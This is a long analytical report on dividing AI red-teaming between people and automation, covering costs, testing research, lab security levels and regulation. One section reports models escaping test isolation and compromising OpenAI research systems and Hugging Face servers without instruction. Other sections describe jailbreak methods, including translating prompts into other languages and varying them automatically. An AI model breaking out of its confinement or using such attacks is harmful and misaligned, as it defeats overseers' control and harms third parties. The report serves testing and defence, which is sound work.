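Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that benchmark comparisons cannot show that human testers are dispensable. Gaikwad reasons that whoever builds a benchmark chooses which harms, attacks and settings to list, and that these choices reflect the builder's own language and surroundings. A test built from the list therefore rarely reveals a harm that the list leaves out. Automation searches the list more thoroughly, but this doesn't reveal that an entry is missing.

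Gaikwad compares this with the early study of encryption. Academics tested whether anyone could break the mathematics, but when the researcher Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures.

Gaikwad accepts that it helps when developers learn of missing harms once a product is in use and then add them, but says that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Harms to people who never appear in that news, or who don't know where to complain, may go unrecorded however quickly developers fix the ones they hear about.

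Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using 75 harmful requests from a standard English benchmark. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. After software translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the model gave unsafe answers to 35 of the 375 translated prompts (9.3%). Gaikwad reported a 0.0013 probability of so large a difference arising by chance, but this figure treats the 375 prompts as independent when they are the same 75 requests in five languages. Another small model scored the answers and no native speaker checked the scores, so some of the 35 may be misclassified. The result still gives a shop whose customers write in Polish good reason to test its assistant in Polish.

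The experiment supports the first two steps better than the third. A person thought of adding five languages, and software then did the translation, testing and scoring on one laptop in about two hours. The agent built by Dheekonda and colleagues can already alter prompts by translating them. Once someone notices that a category is missing, automated tools can search it as they would any other.

The earlier comparisons give mixed support to Gaikwad's argument. Mulla and colleagues, like Nasr and colleagues, gave people and software the same goals, so neither study could show whether people notice missing goals. Nasr and colleagues report that their search seemed to use only attack strategies that people had already published. In the university trial, where nobody supplied a list of flaws, ARTEMIS needed hints to recognise four flaws that it could exploit. That fits the argument, but ARTEMIS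 also broke into a server that every professional had given up on.

Mythos Preview is the hardest case for Gaikwad's claim that software cannot notice a missing category. The model found flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades, though they were new examples of familiar kinds. According to Epoch AI, the browser maker Mozilla rated it as highly as elite security researchers but said it had not uncovered any entirely new class of flaw. None of these results refutes Gaikwad's claim, but it remains unproven. Gaikwad says the claim would fail if an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found local harms as often as people who live with them. Gaikwad also proposes measuring how quickly testers discover unlisted harms, separately from how well they search a known list. None of the comparisons above measured this.

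The shop faces a small version of the same problem. If the assistant refused an undeserved refund but explained which kind of photograph would get the claim approved, the scorer would record a failed attack, even if this happened in all 2,000 attempts. A person who read 20 of the conversations would probably notice, and the developer could then add the behaviour to the scorer. Another language model might also flag it if asked to flag anything odd. Somebody at the shop would still have to decide whether the assistant was helping a fraudster or giving an honest customer good service.

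## How should testing effort be divided between automation and people?

The right division between automated and manual testing depends on how often a firm repeats its tests, what each method costs, and how many new flaws each still finds. No study has shown that any fixed split, such as 80% automated and 20% manual, finds more flaws than another.

*AI Red Teaming* (Das, 2026), a guide from the security vendor Akto, divides the work by task: software covers many known attacks and repeats old ones, while people invent new attacks and judge whether an output is harmful. Percentages that look like recommended splits usually measure something else, such as what was published or what testers chose to do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 190 (83%) were automated, but researchers are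 probably more likely to publish a new automated method than a manual testing session. Volunteers on the Crucible platform chose to use automation in about 5% of cases.

Any percentage split also depends on whether it measures hours or attacks. If a developer spends one day trying 100 attacks by hand and a second day setting up software that runs 9,900 more, the testing is 50% manual by hours but 1% manual by attacks. Staff hours are the more useful measure because small firms run out of them first.

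### When automation pays for itself

Suppose an automated test takes F hours of staff time to set up and c hours each time it runs, while a manual pass takes m hours. After n rounds of testing, automation has cost F + cn hours and manual testing mn hours. The two are equal when:

n = F/(m − c)

If setting up an automated test takes 40 hours, each automated run takes one hour and a manual pass takes nine, automation breaks even after 40/(9 − 1) = 5 runs. Both methods have then taken 45 hours, and automation saves eight hours on every later run. A firm that tests monthly breaks even in five months, but one that tests once a year needs five years, by which time its assistant will probably have changed so much that someone has to rewrite the test.

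The rule assumes that both methods find the same flaws, and it needs a realistic value for c. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* describes automated bug-finding as having an up-front cost and then needing little human input, but somebody still has to read the reports. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* accounts for this work by adding a cost for managing each bug, and compares the total with the cost of patching vulnerabilities that testing would have prevented. In the example, ten reports per run at half an hour each would raise c from one hour to six, and automation would break even on the 14th run. With 16 reports per run, it would never break even.

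Checking AI-generated bug reports can easily cost more than producing them. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven AI models searched the core of Windows for bugs and submitted 334 reports. The cheapest, a DeepSeek model, cost $11 per unique bug, and roughly four in five of its reports were valid. If a specialist on $60 an hour took two hours to check each report, checking would cost about $150 per valid report. For four of the other models, only 47% to 60% of reports were valid, so the specialist would spend about half the time on false alarms. The cheapest model also found only 19 bugs, compared with 116 for the best.

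The break-even point also depends on how much testing the firm would otherwise do by hand. At 15 messages an hour, the 12-person shop's developer would need 20 hours to make 300 attempts, so automation would break even by the third run. But a busy developer would probably send only 20 messages, which takes 80 minutes. Automation then saves only 20 minutes a run and needs 120 runs to break even, or ten years of monthly releases. For the shop, the main benefit of automation is much better evidence, because each run makes 300 attempts instead of 20.

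### Why each new flaw costs more

Research on ordinary software testing helps to show when a firm should switch from repeating quick tests to running slower, more careful ones. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compared two idealised testers. They assumed that a program's possible inputs fall into groups, and that the inputs in a group either all reveal the same error or all reveal none. A random tester often picks inputs from a group it has already tried. A systematic tester analyses the program first and tries each group exactly once, but each of its tests takes r times as long as a random test.

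To cover a share x of all inputs, the systematic tester can be faster on average only if r is below:

1/(e × x × (1 − x))

Here e is the constant 2.718. For 90% of inputs the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41 milliseconds. For 99% of inputs the limit rises to about 37, so systematic testing is more useful to a firm that needs to cover rare cases. The formula overstates the limit, since with groups of equal size the true figure at 90% is only about 2.6.

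Böhme and Paul also designed a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones when those should discover more per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, it did about as well as the better of the two methods or beat both. If complaints to the shop fall into 100 equally common kinds, almost every random message tests a new kind at first, but only one in four does once the software has covered 75 kinds. If a systematic test takes four times as long as a random one, the software should switch at that point. If it takes 100 times as long, the software should continue with random tests until it has covered 99 kinds.

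Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured the diminishing returns of fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs until something goes wrong. They fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug required exponentially more machines. On one network program, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

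This happens because easy flaws turn up first. A flaw that appears in one attempt in 10 takes 10 attempts to find on average, while flaws that appear in one in 20 and one in 40 take 20 and 40. Böhme and Falk estimated the results for hundreds of machines by dividing the times recorded in single-machine runs. They assumed that extra machines would cause no delays, so real costs would be higher.

The same pattern suggests when to pay a person. Suppose the first flaw costs $1 of computing to find and each further flaw costs twice as much as the one before, so that the tenth costs $512 and the 11th $1,024. If a tester paid $60 an hour finds a new flaw every nine hours, at a cost of $540, the firm should buy computing for the first ten flaws and then pay the tester. Software should still run the regression suite, because finding known flaws again is cheap.

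### What carries over to language models

Böhme and Paul's exact numbers do not carry over to language models, because they assumed that the same input always gives the same result, so one test per group was enough. A language model can reply differently to the same prompt, and also to two messages that look alike to a person. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) gives this variability as a reason to automate, because repeating prompts by hand is cumbersome.

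AI attackers also learn from their results instead of choosing inputs at random, which should make them more efficient at first. They can still run out of new things to try, and the automated search described earlier usually did so long before it reached its query limit. In the Windows study, the number of bugs found in a run was almost unrelated to the number of functions the model had inspected (rank correlation −0.04), so inspecting more code was not enough by itself.

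An attacker that learns may settle on a few methods that work. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites earlier findings that training can narrow the range of a model's outputs, and recommends tracking how varied the attacks are as well as how often they succeed. A team could sort its successful attacks by method each month. If 95% of them are variations on the fake approval, the team will probably learn little from another 1,000 attempts.

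Automated attackers don't always narrow to a few kinds of attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained against a range of models, and its developers saw strong variety in its attacks when they read them. The attacker also succeeded substantially more often than human testers. In one comparison, its attacks replaced ones that people had written for existing test scenarios, so people had already decided what counted as success.

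A reliable tool may consistently miss some kinds of attack. In Erdem's 400 penetration tests, the most reliable model never reused a password from one service to enter another, so it could miss attacks that combine services.

### A workflow that uses both

OWASP's *AI security testing* sets out a procedure for prompt injection that gives people and software different jobs. Applied to the shop, it has four stages:

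1. The developer chooses the threats and invents the attacks. Public collections supply a starting set, but somebody who knows the shop has to adapt it to refunds, orders and gift messages.
2. Software varies each attack, for example with synonyms, encodings or different formatting, and sends every version several times. Each attack comes with an automatic check, such as whether the assistant requested a refund for an undamaged order.
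3. The developer reads the apparent successes, confirms that they are real and decides how much harm each could do.
4. Confirmed attacks enter the regression suite, along with the steps and settings needed to repeat them and how often they worked.

The shop should test the whole application, including any filters, because customers never interact with the model directly. OWASP also recommends listing the threats that nobody tested. If the developer never tried the gift message, the report should list it as untested so that nobody assumes it passed.

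Stage 3 needs care when an attack works only in one exact wording, because such an attack can still be serious. OWASP points out that this fragility mainly protects against people who are just playing around. Someone who wants money can use software to find the right wording.

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes automation as useful for clearly bounded exercises but warns that what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective. At one public red-teaming event, the judges worked nonstop for a weekend to evaluate every report by hand. At the shop, a person would have to decide whether a reply was insulting or gave dangerous advice about a faulty kettle.

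### Which tasks can software share?

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (September 2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues divided the work into six tasks. They drew on earlier research and 15 consultations with three industry practitioners, then tried this division on a conversational shopping assistant much like the shop's.

| Task | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | Software suggests messages, and a person selects, edits or ignores them |
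| Reading replies and deciding what to do next | A person works alone |
| Identifying failures | Software flags them, and a person confirms or rejects each one |
| Writing the report | Software drafts it, and a person edits it |
| Grouping findings from many tests | Software works alone |
| Deciding which failures matter | A person works alone |

In the study, 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, attacked the assistant for 12 minutes with this help and 12 minutes without it. The average success rate per attempt rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. About half the students had no successes either way.

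The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because each student decided which attacks had succeeded. When students had AI help, the software flagged a failure in 89% of exchanges, and students chose the same type of failure in 96% of those. They submitted 150 of 160 draft reports unchanged. Some students may have found better attacks, but others may have accepted the software's label. Park and colleagues suggest that in future studies, experts judge the exchanges without knowing which ones involved AI help.

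There is stronger evidence that the suggestions broadened each student's search. The average student tried 3.3 types of attack with help and 2.5 without it. As a group, the students covered every type even without help, so suggestions are likely to matter more at the shop, which has one tester, than at a firm with a varied team. Suggestions can also narrow a tester's thinking. Six students said the examples had influenced the attacks they wrote themselves.

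A tester can reduce both problems by writing down a few attacks before asking for suggestions, and by recording a verdict on each reply before seeing the software's. Both precautions take little effort, though the study did not test them. The study also compared all the AI help with none, so it cannot show whether this division of the six tasks is better than another.

Park and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to replay successful attacks after each fix and to check the AI tools that did the testing. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." If a team changes its scorer and its assistant in the same week, it cannot tell which change made the success rate fall. Each result should therefore include the versions of the attacking model, the scorer and the assistant.

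### How instructions steer the software

Even when software writes, sends and scores every attack, a person has usually told it what to look for. In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues published a study measuring how much those instructions matter. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against each of five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Model failures reduced the number of results they could analyse to 20,812.

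| Instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples of harmful behaviour | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

In the statistical analysis, the kind of harm affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of model did. A typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical difference between models. A firm that compares two assistants using different instructions could therefore mistake a difference in wording for a difference in security.

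The figures for examples and definitions are less certain, partly because the five original sets of instructions differed in more than whether they included examples. One model judged all the attacks, and the harms involved dangerous content and behaviour rather than refunds. But the researchers found similar patterns when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

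The shop would benefit from writing several versions of the instructions. The developer could divide 300 attempts among a short version, one with worked examples and one that describes only the goal. Writing all three takes perhaps half an hour and reduces the risk that one awkward sentence weakens the whole test. The instructions also limit what the test can find. If all three versions mention only refunds, 300 failed attacks provide no evidence about whether the assistant reveals addresses.

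### Prices and tools

Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* lists prices for outside tests, from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system, including its servers and development tools. The page is undated but advertises a conference in November 2025, so prices may have changed. Forrester sells advice on choosing suppliers.

Saitta's minimum budget for IT and development tools would give a 12-person firm $28,800 a year, and even the lowest price would take most of that. The firm would also be spending the money on the part of the work it can most easily do itself. If it has money for outside help, a person with fresh ideas would probably be more useful. Two days of an independent tester's time would cost $3,200 at $200 an hour.

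Three open-source tools cover much of the automated work:

- PyRIT, from Microsoft, runs attacks in batches, including attacks that develop over several messages, and scores the replies.
- garak, from the chipmaker Nvidia, checks a model against a library of known attacks.
- Promptfoo generates attacks on an application and can run them again after each change.

Microsoft says automation let its red team examine a much broader range of risks. The tools are free to download, but model calls cost money. Netguru's *AI Security Testing Costs Overview*, which describes a consultancy's trial of Promptfoo, points out that every attack runs the full AI system. At the shop, one hostile message could trigger a search of the help pages, an order lookup and several model calls. The developer should therefore run the tools on the test system and set a spending limit with the model supplier.

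A tool's ready-made attacks are also a poor match for the shop's main risk, because they aren't written for its refund policy. The developer still has to supply the goal, the 20 original messages and the check for an undeserved refund, which takes up much of the set-up time in the budgets below.

### A year's hours at three firms

The table estimates the staff time needed for the test schedules given earlier. It covers only the refund assistant, leaves out outside testers and the time spent fixing flaws, and rests on these assumptions:

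- A working day is eight hours. The supplier releases two new model versions a year.
- The firms release 12, 24 and 50 other changes a year, in order of size.
- Running a test and checking the results takes one hour for a change and two for a new model version.
- Checking the tests between changes takes 15 minutes a week at the shop, an hour a week at the middle firm, and half an hour on each of 250 working days at the largest.
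- The middle firm reviews six new tools or permissions a year and the largest reviews 12, at four hours each.
- The largest firm's monthly sessions of manual attacks last two days.
- Upkeep of the automated tests takes a quarter of the original set-up time in later years.

| Staff hours | 12 people | 300 developers | 3,000 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up automated tests | 40 | 80 | 160 |
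| Running them and checking results | 29 | 80 | 179 |
| Attacks and reviews by hand | 24 | 120 | 320 |
| First-year total | 93 | 280 | 659 |
| Manual share, first year | 26% | 43% | 49% |
| Total in later years | 63 | 220 | 539 |
| Manual share, later years | 38% | 55% | 59% |

The manual share of hours differs between the firms and rises at each one after the first year, even though none changes its testing policy. The shop, the smallest firm, has the lowest share because set-up takes 43% of its first-year hours. Its testing looks almost entirely automated when measured by attempts, because its software makes about 12,800 a year while its developer, at 15 an hour, makes about 360 in the 24 manual hours.

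The shop needs less than two hours a week in total in the first year. The largest firm needs nearly 13, although a proportional share of its security specialists' time would give the assistant's team only two hours a week. The firm can justify the extra hours if its assistant handles far more money, but it might not need them if the assistant has a low refund cap.

If the shop can spare only 24 hours in the first year, it should postpone the custom automation. It could spend 4 hours checking the fixed rules, 12 trying attacks by hand across the year, and 8 running a free tool with its standard settings. This would leave the shop with weak evidence about rare failures, so it should also lower the refund cap or have a person review more refunds.

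A firm can improve on these guesses by recording, for each confirmed flaw, whether a person or software found it first, how serious it was and how many hours the search and checking took. If people found three serious flaws in 24 hours and software found one in 29 hours, the next few hours should probably go to people. These numbers are small enough for luck to matter, so the firm should move only a few hours at a time. It should also keep some manual sessions, even after a quarter with few findings.

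### What changes as AI gets cheaper

Automated testing is quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This estimate is for AI models in general, so testing costs may fall at a different rate.

A 13-fold fall in model fees would cut the shop's total bill by only about 10%, because most of the bill is for staff time. If each attempt costs five cents in model fees and staff time costs $60 an hour, the shop's 12,800 attempts cost $640 a year and its 93 staff hours cost $5,580. The fall would cut the model fees to about $49. At the firm with 3,000 developers, which makes about 201,500 attempts a year, the same fall would cut the total bill by about 19%.

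The shop could instead spend the same $640 on 13 times as many attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 produced a false alarm that took ten minutes to check, the time spent checking would grow from about two hours a year to 28, more than the shop spends on all its manual testing. The extra attempts might find few new flaws. In the earlier example, where each flaw cost twice as much to find as the one before, software was cheaper than a $540 tester for the first ten flaws. If the price fell 13-fold, software would be cheaper for only three more.

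Staff hours will fall much further if AI also takes over set-up and checking. Agents can already build a test from a goal written in ordinary language. If an agent cut the set-up time in the break-even example from 40 hours to eight, a single automated run would save at least as many hours as the set-up took. A better scorer that halved checking time would save the largest firm about 90 hours a year, more than it would gain from easier set-up. The shop would save about 15 hours a year from better scoring and would gain more from easier set-up.

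Attackers also pay these lower prices. Someone who could afford 500 attempts on the shop last year might afford 6,500 this year, so a test of the same size gives less reassurance than it did. The shop should spend part of its savings on more varied attempts and reserve the developer's manual testing for parts of the assistant that the software has not yet tried.

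## What more must the developers of the most capable models do?

A model developer has to protect its model weights as well as its products, which need the protections described so far. The shop can limit a bad night's losses to £500 by capping refunds, but no similar limit works for stolen weights. A thief can copy the file and run it anywhere without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

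The research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why model weights attract thieves. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief would need only to know the model's structure, which the weights might reveal, and to have the computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. At least one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked irreversibly.

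The thieves may also work for a state. Security teams often judge a system's security by how much an attacker would have to spend to break in, but an intelligence agency that has already built its tools spends little to reuse them. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

A developer's mistakes also spread further than a customer's. Wording that tricks a hosted model into requesting an undeserved refund may work at every shop that uses the model. The developer can fix the hosted model for all of them at once, but cannot fix a stolen copy.

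### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers to stop | Some of the measures it adds | RAND's assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Least privilege, multifactor authentication, access logs | Achievable with commercial products and cloud services |
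| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available | Mostly current best practice, applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that hinders copying, continuous penetration testing, two independent layers of security | Experts differed over details |
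| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, staff who can find unknown flaws, four independent layers | Costly to productivity, and some technology was not ready |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers | Not possible, and likely to need help from national security agencies |

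RAND built the levels from 38 methods of attack, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and asked how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Eight methods were probably feasible only for the state-backed groups in the last two rows. A developer aiming for SL3 therefore doesn't need to defend against those eight, but excellent software security can't make up for weak physical security.

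SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. An employee with access to the weights can steal them without breaking in. SL3 therefore reduces the number of people with access and requires the rest to use software that lets them work with the weights without copying them.

SL4's hardware limits rely on the large size of the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, an intruder could copy them in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries 1 gigabyte a second. If the hardware lets out only 1 megabyte a second, copying takes about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. The same limit would still let through roughly 170,000 words of text a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

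The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND had no data on theft rates at organisations with different protections, so it based the levels on informed opinion rather than measurement.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5, the highest of the five security levels, into requirements for data centres. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, RAND researchers have proposed a national programme to reach SL5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the know-how behind a model. Know-how is harder to keep secret than weights because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

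### Where the laboratories stand

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives its own security a RAND level in its published framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic itself plans to keep at least its existing protections, called ASL-3, and to fund ambitious research on stopping the best-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to reach SL4 unilaterally.

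GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that a pause by one careful developer would let the least careful ones set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but it also relieves Anthropic of its most demanding promise, and any competitor could make the same argument.

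OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encrypted weights, approval by several people, detailed logs, staff screening and limits on how fast anyone can query unreleased models. Several of these controls appear in RAND's SL3. The list does not show how well the controls work, and OpenAI names only insiders as attackers they should stop.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale more directly, recommending roughly SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These were recommendations for future models, not ratings of the company's existing security, and Google DeepMind added that they would do much less good if other developers did not adopt them.

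Practice may lag behind all these documents. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that laboratories sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though they will probably do so less often over time. Any laboratory that does this falls short of SL2.

### When the model is the intruder

RAND's levels cover attempts by people to steal a model. In 2026, developers also had to deal with models that escaped their test environments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got around the controls that isolated them during internal tests of their hacking ability. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards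 to measure what they could do.

Guarding a data centre does little to contain such a model, because the model already runs inside it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It paused reinforcement learning, one form of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began to redesign its networks so that one compromised component would not be enough to reach the internet.

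The shop's refund cap follows the same principle as those network changes but is much easier to build, because the refund assistant can only send requests to a payment check that is a few lines of code. A model that is good at finding software flaws can attack the software that confines it.

### What triggers a new round of testing?

The shop retests when it changes something, but a model developer also has to test when the model's abilities grow, including during training, before any customer can use it.

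| Developer | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every three to six months | A published report on the risks of its models |
| Anthropic | Public release of a significantly more capable model | A separate analysis of that model |
| Anthropic | An internal model that poses significantly greater risks | An analysis within 30 days of that finding |
| OpenAI | Before a covered model's deployment | Automated evaluations, with further evidence to check the findings |
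| OpenAI | An updated model, or reason to think its risks have changed | Possibly a lighter round of evaluations |
| OpenAI | Every six months | A decision on whether to update the safety report for its most capable models |

Many of these triggers depend on the developer's own judgement of whether a model is "significantly" more capable. Neither company cites evidence for the number of months it set as its interval.

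OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.

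GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and immediately extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It confirmed the finding in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026). The first warning came 27 days before release, but the confirmation came only two days before. A developer that tested only finished models would have had very little time to strengthen anything.

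OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) has since proposed an earlier checkpoint, arguing that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. OpenAI is also revising the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026, so the framework's thresholds may change.

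### How do software, staff and outsiders share the testing?

Under its governance framework, OpenAI starts with automated evaluations that are cheap enough to run on every covered model. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove the model has it. OpenAI therefore also considers attacks by human experts, specialists' opinions and more expensive tests by outside organisations. It treats a model's best performance in a test as the minimum the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

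OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which documents the model's safety, describes a similar mix of tests for jailbreaks. A regression suite replayed jailbreaks from earlier test periods, and OpenAI's newest automated attackers searched for new ones. People inside and outside the company also tried to jailbreak the model. The shop's programme has the same parts on a far smaller scale.

Anthropic plans to improve its internal red team until the team finds potential jailbreaks better than all participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This is demanding because the crowd in the prompt injection contest described earlier did better than any individual.

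Outsiders can also check a developer's reasoning. Anthropic requires an external review of a risk report if the model it covers has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review of any report. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete version of the report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Both arrangements give assessors information that ordinary customers cannot get, but the developer still chooses the assessors.

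Microsoft has published an unusually practical account of its red team's work, covering more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products up to October 2024. The team automates attacks and scoring with PyRIT, the tool described earlier. People decide which risks matter and judge outputs that require specialist knowledge, familiarity with a language and culture, or a sense of how a distressed user would react. Microsoft therefore recommends a team with varied backgrounds, but gives no headcount or fixed split for other developers to copy.

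Some of the flaws Microsoft found had little to do with models. In one video-processing product, an outdated software component let an attacker make the server send requests into the internal network. A developer whose testers all work on jailbreaks would miss flaws like this.

### How much staff and money does it take?

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework gives a security headcount or budget. RAND describes what a security team must be able to do at each level, such as deal with state-backed attackers, but not how many people that takes.

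OpenAI's monitoring system checks all the text a model produces and passes suspicious activity to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models being monitored. If running those models costs $10 million, monitoring adds about $2 million. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes such demands as a growing cost of developing advanced AI.

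The monitoring also needs people who can respond at any hour. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty throughout takes 4.8 people working 35 hours each. Three such posts would take about 15 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. Fewer people could cover the same hours if they were on call at home overnight, but OpenAI does not say which arrangement it uses.

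### What does the EU's code of practice require?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever the size of the company. The Act's cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems is separate from this chapter.

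Developers that sign up to the chapter must state which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, a requirement close to RAND's SL3. OpenAI, which wrote its governance framework partly to meet the code, groups its security measures under protecting unreleased weights, securing the software that gives access to them, guarding against insiders, and testing the defences. The testing includes red teaming, penetration tests and outside audits.

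The code also requires developers to evaluate the model thoroughly, including through adversarial testing, and in most cases to use independent outside evaluators. A developer can do without outside evaluators if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

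Under the code, small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps may comply in simpler ways, which can include exemptions from some reporting. They can also ask the EU's AI Office for support with outside evaluation. They must still plan for attackers as strong as those larger firms plan for. Like the Act's other concessions, these measures reduce paperwork without lowering the level of protection.

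### The small laboratory with a powerful model

If a laboratory of 30 developers rented computers and trained a model as capable as those of the largest companies, its weights would be worth as much to a thief as those companies' weights. At the median ratio of security specialists to developers in the BSIMM data, the laboratory would have 0.7 of a specialist. Staffing one security post around the clock would take about five people, seven times as many, and staffing three would take about 15, half the laboratory. A company with 3,000 staff could fill all three posts with 0.5% of its people.

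A small laboratory has some advantages. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, and a firm of 30 almost meets that limit already. It also has fewer offices, suppliers and forgotten copies of the weights to track. But requiring several people to approve access is less useful when they work closely together under the same deadline, and the engineer who sets the access rules may be the one who most often needs an exception.

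The strongest reason for one standard is that a thief can choose the weakest target. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and the chance of theft in a year is 1% at each of the two large developers and 20% at the small one. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 22%. Perfect security at both large developers would reduce it only to 20%, while bringing the small developer's risk down to 1% would reduce it to about 3%. These percentages are invented, but the result holds whenever one developer is much easier to steal from. A theft from the small developer would also affect other developers' customers.

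In its October 2026 proposals, OpenAI asks governments to require model developers, companies that host models, businesses that build on models, and users to secure the systems they control. These duties would depend on what an organisation controls rather than how many people it employs, which fits the division of responsibility described earlier. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such rules, because it can afford to comply with requirements that might stop a smaller competitor.

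The opposing case begins with fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small developers. If a security programme costs $3 million a year regardless of the developer's size, it takes 0.1% of a $3 billion budget and 10% of a $30 million one. Monitoring that costs 20% of the computing bill is fairer, because developers with smaller bills pay less. The costs of round-the-clock staff, elite outside red teams and secure buildings are more likely to exclude small laboratories. Without those laboratories, customers would depend on even fewer suppliers, and a flaw in one supplier's model would affect more customers.

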